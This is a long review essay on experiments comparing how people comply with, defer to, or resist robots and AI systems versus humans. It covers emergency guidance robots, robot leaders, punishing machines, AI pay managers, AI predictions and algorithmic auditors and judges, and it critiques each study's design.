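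The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It had no power over them. Whether they were foolish to switch depends on what they believed about its accuracy. Suppose a participant is right with probability a, the robot is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

(1 − a)·r / [(1 − a)·r + a·(1 − r)]

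When the robot's accuracy (r) is higher than the participant's (a), the robot is more likely to be right when they disagree. A participant who thinks she is right 60% of the time and the robot 80% should switch, because the robot would be right in 73% of their disagreements. In fact, the robot was right half the time and participants 72% of the time, so the robot was right in only about 28% of disagreements. Switching made participants less accurate because they had overestimated the robot.

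Holbrook and colleagues also looked for evidence of deference. People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, and the researchers conclude that participants switched at least partly because they thought the robot competent, rather than out of deference to an authority. That is plausible, but participants rated the robot after the task, when those who had followed its advice several times had a reason to call it intelligent. Participants' confidence is also slight evidence against this explanation. Someone who thought the robot much more accurate than themselves should have felt more confident after siding with it, but those who switched averaged 48.9 out of 100 before and 48.4 after. This suggests that they thought the robot only slightly more accurate than themselves, or that some of them gave in without being convinced.

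Advice and power can push people towards the same choice, but they stop working under different conditions. Suppose the warehouse software tells the picker that aisle six is blocked, and she can see that it's clear. If she normally follows the software because it knows the building, she will ignore it this time. If it can dock her £20 for leaving the route, she may go round anyway, because being right about the aisle doesn't protect her pay. When the software is offline and can't log her movements, it can't dock her pay, but yesterday's good advice about a wet floor is still worth following. An experiment can separate the two influences by telling participants that the robot is guessing, which should remove compliance based on its apparent knowledge but not compliance based on its power.

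Participants in the coins task could see the coins vanishing and had calculated what each one was worth, so they had little reason to defer to ChatGPT's knowledge. Overtrust like that seen in the drone task is therefore unlikely to explain why they followed ChatGPT's rule.

### Following a robot towards danger

Emergencies are harder to classify, because a robot that calls "follow me" is both giving an instruction and implying that it knows the way. In the best-known early experiment, at Georgia Tech, researchers told 42 mostly college-age participants to follow a robot to a conference room, then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with smoke (Christian Science Monitor, *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*). According to CBS News, everyone followed the robot, even those who had just seen it perform badly. The researchers thought that participants saw it as an authority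 figure.

Participants also had a simpler reason to follow the robot, because the researchers had told them to a few minutes earlier. Some may have suspected that the fire was part of the experiment. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that in an earlier study by the same researchers, participants who faced no danger in a virtual building did not follow a faulty robot. It suggests that a sense of real danger makes people trust a robot more, or that people in danger want to hand over responsibility.

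Holbrook's laboratory at the University of California, Merced, has since built virtual emergencies that address the first of these problems. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes the version with a gunman, which includes several steps meant to stop participants from assuming that the simulation requires them to follow the robot. The robot first shows the participant around a virtual university building, then reminds them that they can go anywhere and follows them for two minutes while they explore. It later explains that they can use any visible exit at any time, and the participant chooses the exit from the first building. In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before the shooting starts.

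An experiment reported in December 2026 by the Turlock Journal, in *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026), and by other outlets looked at whether people follow a flawed robot during fires and shootings. According to 홍 (2026), in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, a report for the Korean news site Insight, about 300 students took part. In the fire version, a device round the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. After the robot had twice lost its way and admitted it, 59% of participants followed it past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. When the robot instead switched itself off, every participant fled or hid.

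The group with the switched-off robot shows that people recognised the danger and could save themselves, so the robot's guidance changed what participants did. The experiment doesn't show that people defer to robots more than to humans, since no human guide took part. A person in a hi-vis jacket who had made the same two wrong turns might have led just as many students into the fire, or more. The fire was also simulated, so following the robot had no consequences for participants outside the headset. That makes it difficult to call their choice sub-optimal in the way that giving up money is. The laboratory has been working on suits that deliver electrical stimulation, so that a simulated injury would hurt.

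Participants who liked robots were more likely to follow, which could reflect trust or just sociability. Holbrook suggests in UC Merced's *How I AI* that people may also follow because they stop feeling personally responsible when a robot seems to be "in charge". If he is right, a robot can gain something like formal authority just by taking the lead, without a title or any way to enforce its instructions. An experiment could test this by having the robot tell participants beforehand that they are in charge in an emergency. Fewer people should then follow the robot, even though it would seem to know just as much about the building.

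### Why the results differ

The three experiments that report compliance rates for both a machine and a human differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Human giving the instruction | Task | Complied with machine | Complied with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Manitoba | Experimenter in a lab coat | Rename files for up to 80 minutes | 46% | 86% |
| SWPS University | Experimenter in the laboratory | Change file extensions | 63% | 75% |
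| Suri and colleagues | Stranger named on a screen | Give up coins | 64.3% | 63.9% |

Whether the human was physically present probably explains much of the difference between these results. In both file experiments the human was in the room and could look disappointed, whereas in the coins task the Prolific user and ChatGPT were both present only as text. Obedience in Milgram's experiments also fell sharply when people could stop without confronting anyone. If this explanation is right, people obeyed the robots less because quitting in front of a machine is less embarrassing, and the coins task showed no gap because participants had no reason to feel embarrassed in either case. Running the file task with typed instructions from a person and from ChatGPT would test this. If the gap vanished, that would suggest that replacing a manager with software may weaken compliance when the manager works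 on site, but may not when the manager only sends messages.

The type of task also matters. The coins rule requires one small sacrifice within a few seconds, and a participant may follow it before thinking much about who made it. Someone who renames files for eighty minutes has plenty of time to question why she is obeying a robot. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), which reviews experiments on conformity with robots, finds the results inconsistent and lists the type of task among the likely reasons. One study in the review found that people follow a robot's advice mainly when they think the stakes are low. That finding is hard to reconcile with the drone and fire results, unless participants in those experiments remembered that nobody would really die.

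The moral content of the instructions could explain why Lanz and colleagues found a gap and Suri and colleagues did not. Someone who does wrong on a manager's orders can blame the manager, but may find it harder to blame software that seems to have no mind. People don't need anyone to blame when they are only told to wait for a plus sign. Participants in the coins task clearly felt more distant from ChatGPT than from a person but obeyed both equally, so an apparent lack of mind doesn't seem to reduce compliance with a harmless rule. However, Holbrook's suggestion that people pass responsibility to robots conflicts with this explanation, and no experiment here has compared harmless and harmful instructions from the same AI and the same human.

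Evidence on how a robot's body affects people's responses is mixed. In the virtual emergencies, 69% of participants followed a humanoid robot and 49% followed a less human-looking one. In the drone task, it made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and in a second experiment participants trusted the most human-looking version only modestly more than the least human-looking one. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites four earlier studies in which a robot's human-likeness had no significant effect on compliance, and one in which people complied more with a robot security guard when they saw it as more human-like. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid that makes errors, especially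 when it is an expressive conversation partner. The students in the fire had also seen errors and may well have been suspicious, but they had seconds to decide and the robot was already moving.

The gap in the table also shrinks over time. The Manitoba experiment dates from the early 2010s, the Polish one appeared in 2025, and Suri and colleagues collected their data at the end of 2025. Lanz and colleagues' article appeared online in March 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, so most of their participants had probably never used anything like it. Familiarity may have made people readier to take instructions from AI. But the task, the machine and the human's position also changed, and three results are too few to separate their effects. The two file experiments are the most alike, but they used different robots in different countries. Repeating the Manitoba experiment with a current language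 model speaking through the same small robot would show how much of the 40-point gap came from stilted conversation and long pauses.

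## Experiments in which the AI or human controls pay or punishment

No experiment appears to have compared a human and an AI giving the same instruction, both with and without the power to punish. Existing experiments each cover part of this comparison. In one, an AI set people's pay, and in another, a machine locked people's arms when they made mistakes. When researchers also tested a human with similar power, the human usually had more influence.

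### Robots with power over a bonus

In the closest match, Huajie Jay Cao, Minrui Chen, Wei Peng and Hee Rin Lee (2026) ran three experiments with 431 people. According to *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, a review of their paper by CHI 2026 map, participants worked online with a simulated robot and made allocation decisions under uncertainty, answering on a continuous scale. The leader had real authority as well as a title, because the leader made the final decision and allocated the bonus.

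In the first two experiments, either the robot or a human held this power. The researchers gave some participants reasons to think the power was legitimate, based on competence and fair procedure, gave others similar reasons to think it was illegitimate, and gave the rest no explanation. Participants complied more with a robot whose power seemed legitimate than with one whose power didn't. The third experiment compared a robot leader with a human leader and let participants form their own views of the leader's legitimacy. They saw the robot as less legitimate and complied with it less, and the difference in perceived legitimacy statistically accounted for the difference in compliance.

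This favours the legitimacy account over pure deterrence. But, as with Lanz and colleagues' supervisors, participants may have expected a human leader to hold a grudge if ignored, and here a grudge could have cost them part of the bonus.

The reported results compare legitimate robots with illegitimate ones, and robot leaders with human ones, so they do not show how much the power itself adds to compliance. They also do not show whether participants complied too much or too little, because it is unclear what participants gained or lost by following the leader. CHI 2026 map adds that the manipulation of legitimacy was fairly weak, so stronger reasons to accept or reject a robot's power might have had a larger effect.

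Saunderson and Nejat had already found that authority could make a robot less persuasive. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* explains how they separated formal from real authority. They used Pepper, the robot from the Polish file experiment. For some participants, Pepper was the experimenter and the only one they dealt with. For others, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper. Everyone did a set of three tasks twice. Pepper offered money for correct answers the first time and imposed financial penalties for incorrect ones the second time.

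The researchers measured how far Pepper shifted each participant's second answer away from the first. Pepper was generally more persuasive as a helper than as the experimenter. Saunderson said in Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* that the team had expected the opposite, because people in authority usually persuade better than peers do. Saunderson's explanation was again legitimacy, meaning that people have to accept that a robot is entitled to authority before its authority helps it persuade them.

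Another possible explanation is that participants trusted Pepper's answers less when it was the experimenter because no person had vouched for it, whatever they thought of its right to be in charge. Participants who met Pepper as a helper also met a human experimenter, who had in effect vouched for it. An experiment in which a human introduces Pepper in both roles and then leaves the room would separate the two explanations.

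Participants in this experiment also had no financial reason to obey. Pepper paid for correct answers and penalised incorrect ones, whether or not they matched its advice. If a correct answer earned $1 in the first set of tasks and an incorrect answer cost $1 in the second, for example, being right would be worth $1 more than being wrong in both sets. As in the drone task, a participant should therefore side with Pepper whenever she thinks it is more accurate than she is. Pepper's title and its control of the money matter to that choice only as clues to its accuracy. Without knowing how accurate Pepper's advice was, one can't say whether participants complied too much or too little. If the advice was good, those who resisted the authoritative Pepper complied too little. Because the order of the tasks was fixed, any difference between rewards and penalties could also come from practice or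 tiredness.

Other experiments suggest that authority increases a robot's influence. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites one in which people complied more with a robot that seemed to have greater authority than the experimenter. In another, participants worked with a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced them more. These findings could be consistent with Saunderson and Nejat's if participants saw the robot's authority as legitimate in some experiments but not in others. That is a reasonable guess, but it will fit any results unless researchers deliberately vary legitimacy, as Cao and colleagues did, or measure it before people choose.

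### Punishment from a machine

In *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, Jois and Wagner (2021) studied direct punishment by a robot. They had 40 people sort coloured chips while wearing a plywood exoskeleton that could lock their arms. Participants received $11, plus $3 if they sorted 40 chips in two minutes. The task was deliberately confusing. A container's label might spell "red" in blue letters, and the instructions switched without warning between sorting by the word and sorting by the colour of the lettering.

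Anyone who made a mistake or worked too slowly heard a recorded voice ordering them to stop for ten seconds. In one of the two rounds, the exoskeleton also locked their arms for that time. The machine punished half the participants automatically, and the experimenter punished the other half by pressing a button that worked only when the software had detected a mistake or slow sorting. Both groups therefore faced much the same risk of the same punishment for a given mistake. Few comparisons of humans and machines control the odds of punishment this well, although some participants may still have expected the human to be lenient.

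Participants served every punishment in 30 of 40 rounds (75%) when the human punished them, and in 21 of 40 (53%) when the machine did. Participants who didn't comply kept sorting when they were supposed to stop. The experimenter sat in the same place and watched in both groups. Jois and Wagner suggest that people felt less social pressure when the machine punished them.

Someone who sorts a chip correctly every 2.5 seconds needs 100 seconds for all 40, so she has time to serve two pauses, but serving a third loses her the $3. If nothing further happened to people who ignored the voice, stopping for the third pause was over-compliance by the material standard, and there was more of it with the human punisher than with the machine. But Jois and Wagner left the briefing vague on purpose, and a participant might reasonably have feared losing her bonus for ignoring a punishment. She might also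 have thought that carrying on was cheating. One participant who ignored the pauses had taken the voice for a "warning", and others said they wanted the bonus.

The gap is weaker evidence than the p-value of .036 suggests, because Jois and Wagner's test treated the 80 rounds as independent. Each of the 40 people contributed two rounds, and 31 of them either complied fully in both or fell short in both, so the test in effect counted many people twice.

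Participants punished by the machine also made more mistakes than those punished by the human, by about 2.3 per round when the punishment was only verbal and 1.7 when it was also physical. Jois and Wagner had predicted the opposite because they expected people to find a machine's punishment less upsetting. People may have found it harder to concentrate while wearing a device that could seize up without a human triggering it. No scored round was free of the threat of punishment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the threat itself causes errors.

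These extra mistakes could explain part of the gap in compliance, because more mistakes meant more punishments and so more chances to defy the machine. Ignoring a single pause was enough to make the whole round count as a failure. A participant with a 93% chance of obeying each punishment would obey all of them in about 75% of rounds with four punishments, but only about 65% of rounds with six. Defiance may also have caused some of the mistakes, since people who kept sorting with locked arms probably put more chips in the wrong place. Recording the response to each punishment separately would settle this.

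Earlier field studies that Jois and Wagner cite suggest that acting like an enforcer doesn't reliably substitute for real power. In one, a humanoid robot asked pedestrians to stop looking at their phones, and more of them complied when it approached like a security guard telling someone off. In another, a robot security guard got less compliance when it behaved very aggressively.

### Lower pay from an AI manager

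Employers more often punish through pay than through restraint. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 experienced Minecraft players work under different managers inside the video game. Each worker had three ten-minute attempts at making an iron pickaxe, which requires first collecting materials and building simpler tools. After each attempt, the manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating determined the bonus. The study used two working AI systems, so participants were responding to real decisions by software rather than to decisions that researchers only pretended came from an AI.

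The first AI followed rules based on how quickly a worker progressed towards the pickaxe. The second, which was harsher, was trained on online workers' ratings of videos of people playing. Some human managers decided alone, and others saw the first AI's recommendation before deciding.

| Manager | Beginner (no bonus) | Intermediate (20 cents) | Advanced (50 cents) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
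| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on video ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet workers thought its evaluations equally fair and reported no clear loss of motivation. The harsher AI paid about 60% less, and workers thought its evaluations less fair and reported less motivation. Dong and colleagues conclude that, up to a point, an AI can cut pay without provoking the reaction that would restrain a human manager.

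Their explanation is that people take a low rating from an AI less personally. When a human rated them, workers whose rating matched their self-rating thought the evaluation much fairer than workers who were rated lower than their self-rating, and workers who were rated higher thought it fairer still. When the rule-based AI rated them, these differences were less than half as large. When a human delivered ratings shaped by the same AI's advice, the differences were not clearly smaller than with a human alone, which suggests that the apparent source of a rating matters.

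A simpler explanation for much of the result may be that workers didn't know they were being underpaid. Each saw only their own manager's ratings. Before starting, 61% of workers rated themselves as intermediate, and the rule-based AI gave that rating 88% of the time. It saved money mainly by almost never awarding the top bonus, and there was no clear evidence that it rated workers below their own assessment more often than humans did. A worker who thought herself intermediate and received 20 cents had little reason for resentment, because she couldn't see that a human might have given her 50. Telling workers what the human managers paid on average would show whether they tolerate lower pay or just don't notice it.

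The human managers also rated workers generously, giving the top rating in 46% of cases, although only 31% of workers had claimed it for themselves. The workers' pay didn't come out of the managers' own money, and the managers received a fixed 50 cents per round whatever ratings they gave. Managers with a budget might have paid closer to what the AI did.

The stakes were also small. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, and over three rounds the rule-based AI's lower bonuses reduced a worker's total pay by 4%, from about $8.67 to $8.34. People who accept losing 33 cents in a game may not accept losing 40% of their wages. The two AIs also may not have differed in their effect on motivation. The estimated change in motivation was −0.07 under the rule-based AI (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.05) and −0.14 under the harsher one (−0.26 to −0.01), and the intervals overlap widely.

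This experiment shows that people can accept an AI's real authority over their pay without much complaint, which is some evidence against the idea that they always find such power illegitimate. It shows neither over-compliance nor under-compliance, because the managers gave no instructions that workers could refuse. Working hard still made sense, since a better performance could earn a larger bonus. Workers could hardly protest, because they couldn't talk to each other or to their managers.

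Earlier studies of management by AI had mixed results. Dong and colleagues cite experiments in which it reduced motivation, including work by Schlund and Zitek (2024), who found that people resisted surveillance by algorithms more than surveillance by humans. Other studies found higher productivity under AI management, particularly when workers valued an AI's consistency or expected a human manager to be biased. Jois and Wagner describe an experiment in which people assembled parts alongside a robot. Participants were more eager to work with the robot again when it had more authority over how the team divided the work. People may mind a machine's authority less when it helps them get a job done than when it watches or punishes them.

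### Giving up a dollar because of a prediction

An AI can also cost people money without giving them any instructions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment in which a powerful predictor has already foreseen a person's choice. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Before choosing, they learned that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both.

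Participants could no longer change what was in Box B, so taking both boxes paid exactly $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever the prediction was. No AI had actually made a prediction, and Naito and Shirado told participants nothing about the supposed AI's accuracy.

In the first experiment, with 200 people, 41% gave up the guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined the contents of Box B. In the second, with 601 people, the shares were 42–45% with the AI and 15% with a random device. Some participants in the second experiment first chatted with a version of GPT-4.1, which asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck. It was instructed to end by saying that it knew what they would do next. The conversation made no clear difference, and just mentioning an AI's prediction was enough to raise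 the share who gave up the dollar.

Across both experiments, about 43% of participants in the AI groups gave up the dollar, so the average loss was 43 cents. Naito and Shirado report this as 10.7–42.9% of earnings. The loss is 10.7% if the AI always predicts that people will take only Box B, so that taking both pays $4, and 42.9% if it always predicts that they will take both, so that taking both pays $1. Some people also gave up the dollar when the device was random, so the AI didn't cause the whole loss.

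The AI's prediction resembles a sanction in one respect, since someone considering taking both boxes stands to gain $1 and may fear losing $3 for it. But a sanction can deter people only if their choice affects their chance of suffering it, and here the $3 was either in the box already or not. Participants who left the dollar behind behaved as if the AI could still punish them for taking it. This is a kind of costly submission. It isn't strictly over-compliance, because there was no rule, order, request or advice to follow, but it has the same material result, since participants lost money without protecting anyone else from harm.

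Naito and Shirado do not regard the choice as necessarily irrational. On one view, called evidential reasoning, a person should treat her own choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability q, she expects

3q from taking only Box B, and 1 + 3(1 − q) from taking both

so leaving the dollar is better when q is above two-thirds. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this reasoning is sound. On the opposing view, known as causal reasoning, only the effects of a choice count, and the choice has no effect on the contents of the box.

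Even evidential reasoning doesn't justify the average participant giving up the dollar. In the second experiment, people in the AI groups thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 and taking both boxes is worth $2.14. Some people must have put the accuracy above the break-even point of two-thirds, but those who gave up the dollar did not have clearly higher estimates than those who took it. Naito and Shirado infer that people also differ in how closely they link what they do to what they expected to do, but their experiments did not measure this directly.

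Some participants seem to have been trying to outwit the AI rather than defer to it. One assumed that the AI had classified them as risk-averse, so they did the opposite of what they thought it would predict. If the AI had predicted that they would play safe and take both boxes, this plan would have left them with an empty box and no dollar. People who were more willing to take risks also gave up the dollar more often. The 43% who gave it up therefore probably include some people who were gambling or confused, as well as some who deferred to the AI's supposed ability to predict their choice. Poor knowledge of AI doesn't explain the result, because participants who knew more about AI were more likely to leave the dollar.

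Experience of losing money reduced the effect. In another experiment, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the AI's prediction and their earnings after each round. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, anyone who took only Box B got nothing. The share who took only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 31% in the last. Naito and Shirado point out that this is twice the 15% who took only Box B with a random device in the earlier experiment. But those participants chose only once, and nobody made repeated choices with a random device, so it is hard to say how much of the 31% was due to the AI.

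Naito and Shirado compared the AI with human experts only in three imaginary scenarios, which they gave to 303 people. In one, a company had interviewed a job applicant, predicted whether she would also interview elsewhere, and made its final decision based on that prediction. She then had to decide whether to accept an interview with another company. Declining it couldn't affect the first company's decision. Across the scenarios, people gave up the available benefit in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had. The difference between the AI and the expert was statistically significant (p = .032).

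So people may be somewhat more submissive to a human's prediction than to an AI's. But participants' answers had no consequences for them, and some answers expressed dislike of the company rather than a view about the prediction. One person didn't want to work for an employer that let an AI guess whether applicants would interview elsewhere. An experiment with real money and a human predictor would be better evidence.

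Behaving as a system predicts is often more sensible at work than it was in the laboratory. Suppose the warehouse software predicts every Sunday which pickers will take short cuts and gives them the worst shifts for the coming week. The rota is final, so a picker who walks the long way on Monday can't improve that week's shifts. But if the software learns from what she does, she may improve the next week's. Her caution then has a practical benefit, so it would be a mistake to call it submission. Naito and Shirado's participants could not benefit in this way, because the AI's supposed prediction never depended on what they had done before.

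### Control of pay without the power to punish refusal

The machines in these experiments controlled money or movement, but most of them couldn't punish someone for refusing an instruction.

| Experiment | What the machine controlled or seemed to control | What the outcome depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Saunderson and Nejat | Payments and penalties | Whether answers were correct |
| Jois and Wagner | Pauses and locked arms | Mistakes and slow sorting |
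| Dong and colleagues | Bonuses | Performance in the game |
| Naito and Shirado | The contents of Box B | A supposed prediction made beforehand |
| Cao and colleagues | The final decision and the bonus | The leader's decision |

Only the last of these comes close to the picker's situation, in which whoever gives the order can also dock her pay for disobeying it. Even there, it is unclear whether participants thought they would be penalized for ignoring the leader. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react to a machine with power than of whether they obey it out of fear.

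Despite that limit, they can be compared with the experiments in which nobody had power to punish. In those, compliance was between zero and 40 percentage points higher with a human than with a machine, and the coins task had the smallest gap. The gap was 22 points for Jois and Wagner's punishments and 10 points for Naito and Shirado's imaginary predictions. Cao and colleagues also found less compliance with the robot. If power made people especially submissive to machines, the gap should shrink or reverse when machines have it, as in the invented figures for the picker. These results don't suggest a reversal, but the tasks differ too much to rule one out.

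This might change if people couldn't refuse the punishment. In Jois and Wagner's experiment, people could ignore the machine's order to stop, so its punishments worked only if they chose to accept them. Jois and Wagner suggest testing a punishment that nobody can refuse, such as taking away the bin of chips. Much of the software that manages people at work can impose such punishments. When an app pauses a courier's account, he stops receiving orders whether or not he thinks the app has a right to punish him. Doubts about legitimacy may then have less effect on whether he obeys than on how much he resents the system or how hard he looks for ways around it.

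The coins task could provide the missing comparison if participants knew who would decide whether to fine rule-breakers $2, ChatGPT or another person. If people complied more when ChatGPT decided, even when they thought a fine was no more likely, that would be the first good evidence that people are especially deferential to an AI that can punish them.

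## Experiments with automated auditors and judges

Auditors and judges decide penalties for what people have already done, rather than giving orders. Participants in Jois and Wagner's experiment could ignore a machine's punishment, but people can't ignore an auditor who pays them less. They can only choose beforehand whether to obey a rule, without knowing how the auditor or judge will respond. They may expect a machine to respond differently from a human, in which case Becker's condition implies that they should behave differently too.

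### Lying to an auditor

The experiment closest to a real audit is in *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025). In it, 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany each drew a card with a number from one to six, looked at it in private, and reported the number on a computer. One student per session won €15 times the number she had reported, so a student who drew a two could claim €30 honestly or up to €90 by lying.

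The auditor then checked the winner in two steps. Suppose she had drawn a and reported r. The auditor looked at her card with probability r/10, so higher claims attracted more scrutiny. If the card didn't match, the auditor cut the prize with probability (r − a)/r, so small exaggerations often went unpunished. The overall chance of punishment was therefore

(r/10) × (r − a)/r = (r − a)/10

Each extra step of exaggeration added ten percentage points to the risk. A punished liar received €7.50 times her true number, half of what she would have received for reporting it honestly.

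Of the 100 cards, 95 were twos. The students didn't know this, but it let the researchers tell who had lied. For a winner with a two, the average prize was €30 for reporting a two, €42 for a three, €51 for a four, €57 for a five and €60 for a six. Reporting a six instead of a five added only €3 on average and raised the risk of getting €15 from 30% to 40%, so a cautious liar might stop at five. Only an extremely cautious student would tell the truth for financial reasons alone. Honest students therefore gave up money on average, though less than €2 each, because only about one in 17 won the prize. Their honesty wasn't strictly over-compliance, since lying took money from the researchers.

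The experimenter audited some students by drawing numbered balls from urns, and a simple computer algorithm audited the others using the same probabilities. Some students with each auditor read the full rules, and the rest learned only that the human or the machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to cut the prize. The last column of the table includes honest students as zeros.

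| Auditor | Rules | Students | Share who lied | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Disclosed | 48 | 48% | 1.1 |
| Machine | Disclosed | 41 | 49% | 1.2 |
| Human | Hidden | 43 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Machine | Hidden | 38 | 58% | 2.2 |

When students knew the rules, having a human or a machine as the auditor made almost no difference. When they didn't know the rules, they exaggerated more to the machine than to the human (p = .030). Of the 38 students who faced the machine without knowing the rules, 18 claimed a six, 16 told the truth and only four told a smaller lie. The share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the clearer effect was on the size of the lies.

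The groups were small, and the hypotheses were not preregistered. When the rules were disclosed, the data were still consistent with a true gap of 20 percentage points in the share of liars, in either direction. The experimenter checked the winner's card in the machine groups too, so those students would also have faced a person if caught.

Students lied more to the machine even though 83% to 91% of each group considered humans more error-prone. At least 93% also thought humans had more discretion. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that students lied less to humans because being caught by a person is more embarrassing. They cite earlier experiments in which people who couldn't be caught cheated more when they dealt with a machine, and a tax study in which people were more willing to misreport to software than to a human professional. But embarrassment alone doesn't explain why the gap in lying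 disappeared when students knew the rules.

Beliefs about discretion could explain the pattern better. Suppose a student thinks that the machine will punish every lie with the same probability, q, whatever its size. If she drew a two, claiming r is worth on average

15r·(1 − q) + 15q

which rises with r whenever q is below 100%. A six is then always the best lie, and it beats honesty as long as q is below 80%. A student who expects a human to overlook a small exaggeration but not a large one has a reason to claim a three or a four. On this account, students told the machine either the truth or the biggest possible lie because they expected it to make no allowance for small lies.

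Protte and Mir Djawadi found no significant link between perceived discretion and the size of lies, which seems to count against this account. But nearly everyone thought humans had more discretion, so the analysis could hardly separate the effect of that belief from the effect of having a human auditor. Perceived error did matter, as liars whose auditor was the type they considered more error-prone exaggerated by about 0.75 more.

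The experiment did not measure how likely each student thought punishment was for each possible report. Protte and Mir Djawadi recommend that future studies ask about detection risk directly. If students expected the same odds of punishment from both auditors and still told bigger lies to the machine, embarrassment would be the better explanation. Neither explanation involves deference to the machine, since students complied with it less, if anything, than with the human auditor when the rules were hidden.

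### Whether a machine's sentence deters more

In *Perceptions of Justice*, Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024) tested whether people think a sentence deters others more when an AI program decides it than when a judge does. They gave each of 209 people one of two short stories. In one, somebody refused to pick up their dog's mess and received two hours of community service. In the other, somebody set fire to dry grass, burned down ten hectares of old forest and received a year in prison. Either a judge or an AI program had decided the sentence, and respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much it would discourage people from doing the same.

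| Offence | Sentence from a judge | Sentence from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dog mess | 3.84 | 5.07 |
| Setting fire to dry grass | 4.37 | 3.94 |

The AI's sentence seemed clearly more discouraging for dog mess, but the difference for fire could easily be due to chance. Across both offences, the AI had a statistically significant advantage of about half a point, though this average doesn't describe either offence well.

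Grolleau and colleagues suggest that people value an AI's consistency for minor, standard offences, but think serious crimes need a human who can weigh motives and express society's condemnation. The researchers had no data to test this. Perceived fairness doesn't explain the dog-mess result, because respondents rated the two sentences as almost equally fair (5.57 for the judge's and 5.61 for the AI's).

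Both versions of each story gave the same sentence, but respondents may have expected different sanctions because they assumed different chances of being caught. The stories described someone the authorities had already caught and didn't say how often offenders get away with it. A respondent who read about an AI might have assumed heavier surveillance. That assumption could account for the whole difference in the case of dog mess, where owners escape punishment mainly by not being seen. Stating in both versions that, say, one offender in twenty gets caught would show how much of the difference remained.

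The survey also asked what other people would do, not what respondents would do themselves. Grolleau and colleagues chose this because most respondents would probably never set a fire under either system, so asking about their own behaviour would have revealed little. The answers are therefore beliefs about deterrence, which may be wrong. Respondents gained nothing by answering carefully, and they were a convenience sample of students, friends and relatives. In the fire story, the average age was 43 for those who read about the AI and 30 for those who read about the judge. A stronger test would give people a small, real temptation and record whether they resist it under each kind of judge.

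Other evidence suggests that people do expect machines to convict more readily. English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, asked people to predict how human and computer judges would decide cases with limited evidence. In four experiments, participants expected the computer to be more likely to convict, whether the evidence was a witness's testimony or a general statistic. A fifth experiment also included judges who had to decide whether to reward someone for suspected good behaviour, and participants again expected the computer to be more willing to act on the evidence. People may therefore see computers as less hesitant than human judges, rather than harsher. Anyone who expects a computer judge to convict more readily has good reason to behave better under one.

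### Choosing who punishes

In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) let participants who had broken a rule choose who would punish them, which can reveal what they expected from each punisher. The participants played a public-good game. In each round, four contributors received 200 points each and decided how many to put into a common project. Every point in the project paid half a point to each of the four, so the group gained from each contribution, but a contributor came out half a point ahead by keeping a point. Anyone who put in less than 200 points faced a penalty and chose whether it would come from a computer or from a fifth person, who observed the group and contributed nothing.

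The game had three versions. In the first, the computer and the observer both had to follow a table that fixed the penalty for each contribution. In the second, the computer picked at random between two tables, one harsher than the other, while the observer could choose. In the third, participants saw no table and knew only that they would lose some points.

With the sample table in the instructions, holding back points never left a participant better off. Someone who contributed 100 of the 200 points gained 50 by keeping the rest but lost 95 to the penalty. Yet contributions averaged about 160 to 166 points in the three versions. Anyone who held back much under a similar table was under-complying, because they would have been better off obeying the rule.

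Rule-breakers preferred the computer when the penalty was uncertain and they had held back a lot. The second version shows why this could make sense. For someone who contributed 100 points, the milder table took 95 points and the harsher one 150, so the computer cost 122.5 points on average. If h is the chance that the observer will pick the harsher table, the observer costs

95 + 55h

and the computer is the better choice when h is above one half. Someone who has kept nearly everything for herself may well expect the observer to be angry. Someone who held back only ten points can hope for sympathy. If this is why they chose as they did, people don't expect humans to be lenient in general. They expect leniency for small breaches and severity for large ones.

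Serious offenders might instead have chosen the computer because they were ashamed to have a person judge them. But the observer saw everybody's contributions anyway, and shame should also have led them to choose the computer when a single table fixed the penalty. Their preference depended on uncertainty, which suggests that they were thinking mainly about the size of the penalty. Researchers could test this directly by paying them to predict the observer's choice accurately, or by telling them how often observers had picked the harsher table before. If serious offenders still chose the computer after learning that observers were usually mild, fear of a harsh penalty could not be the reason.

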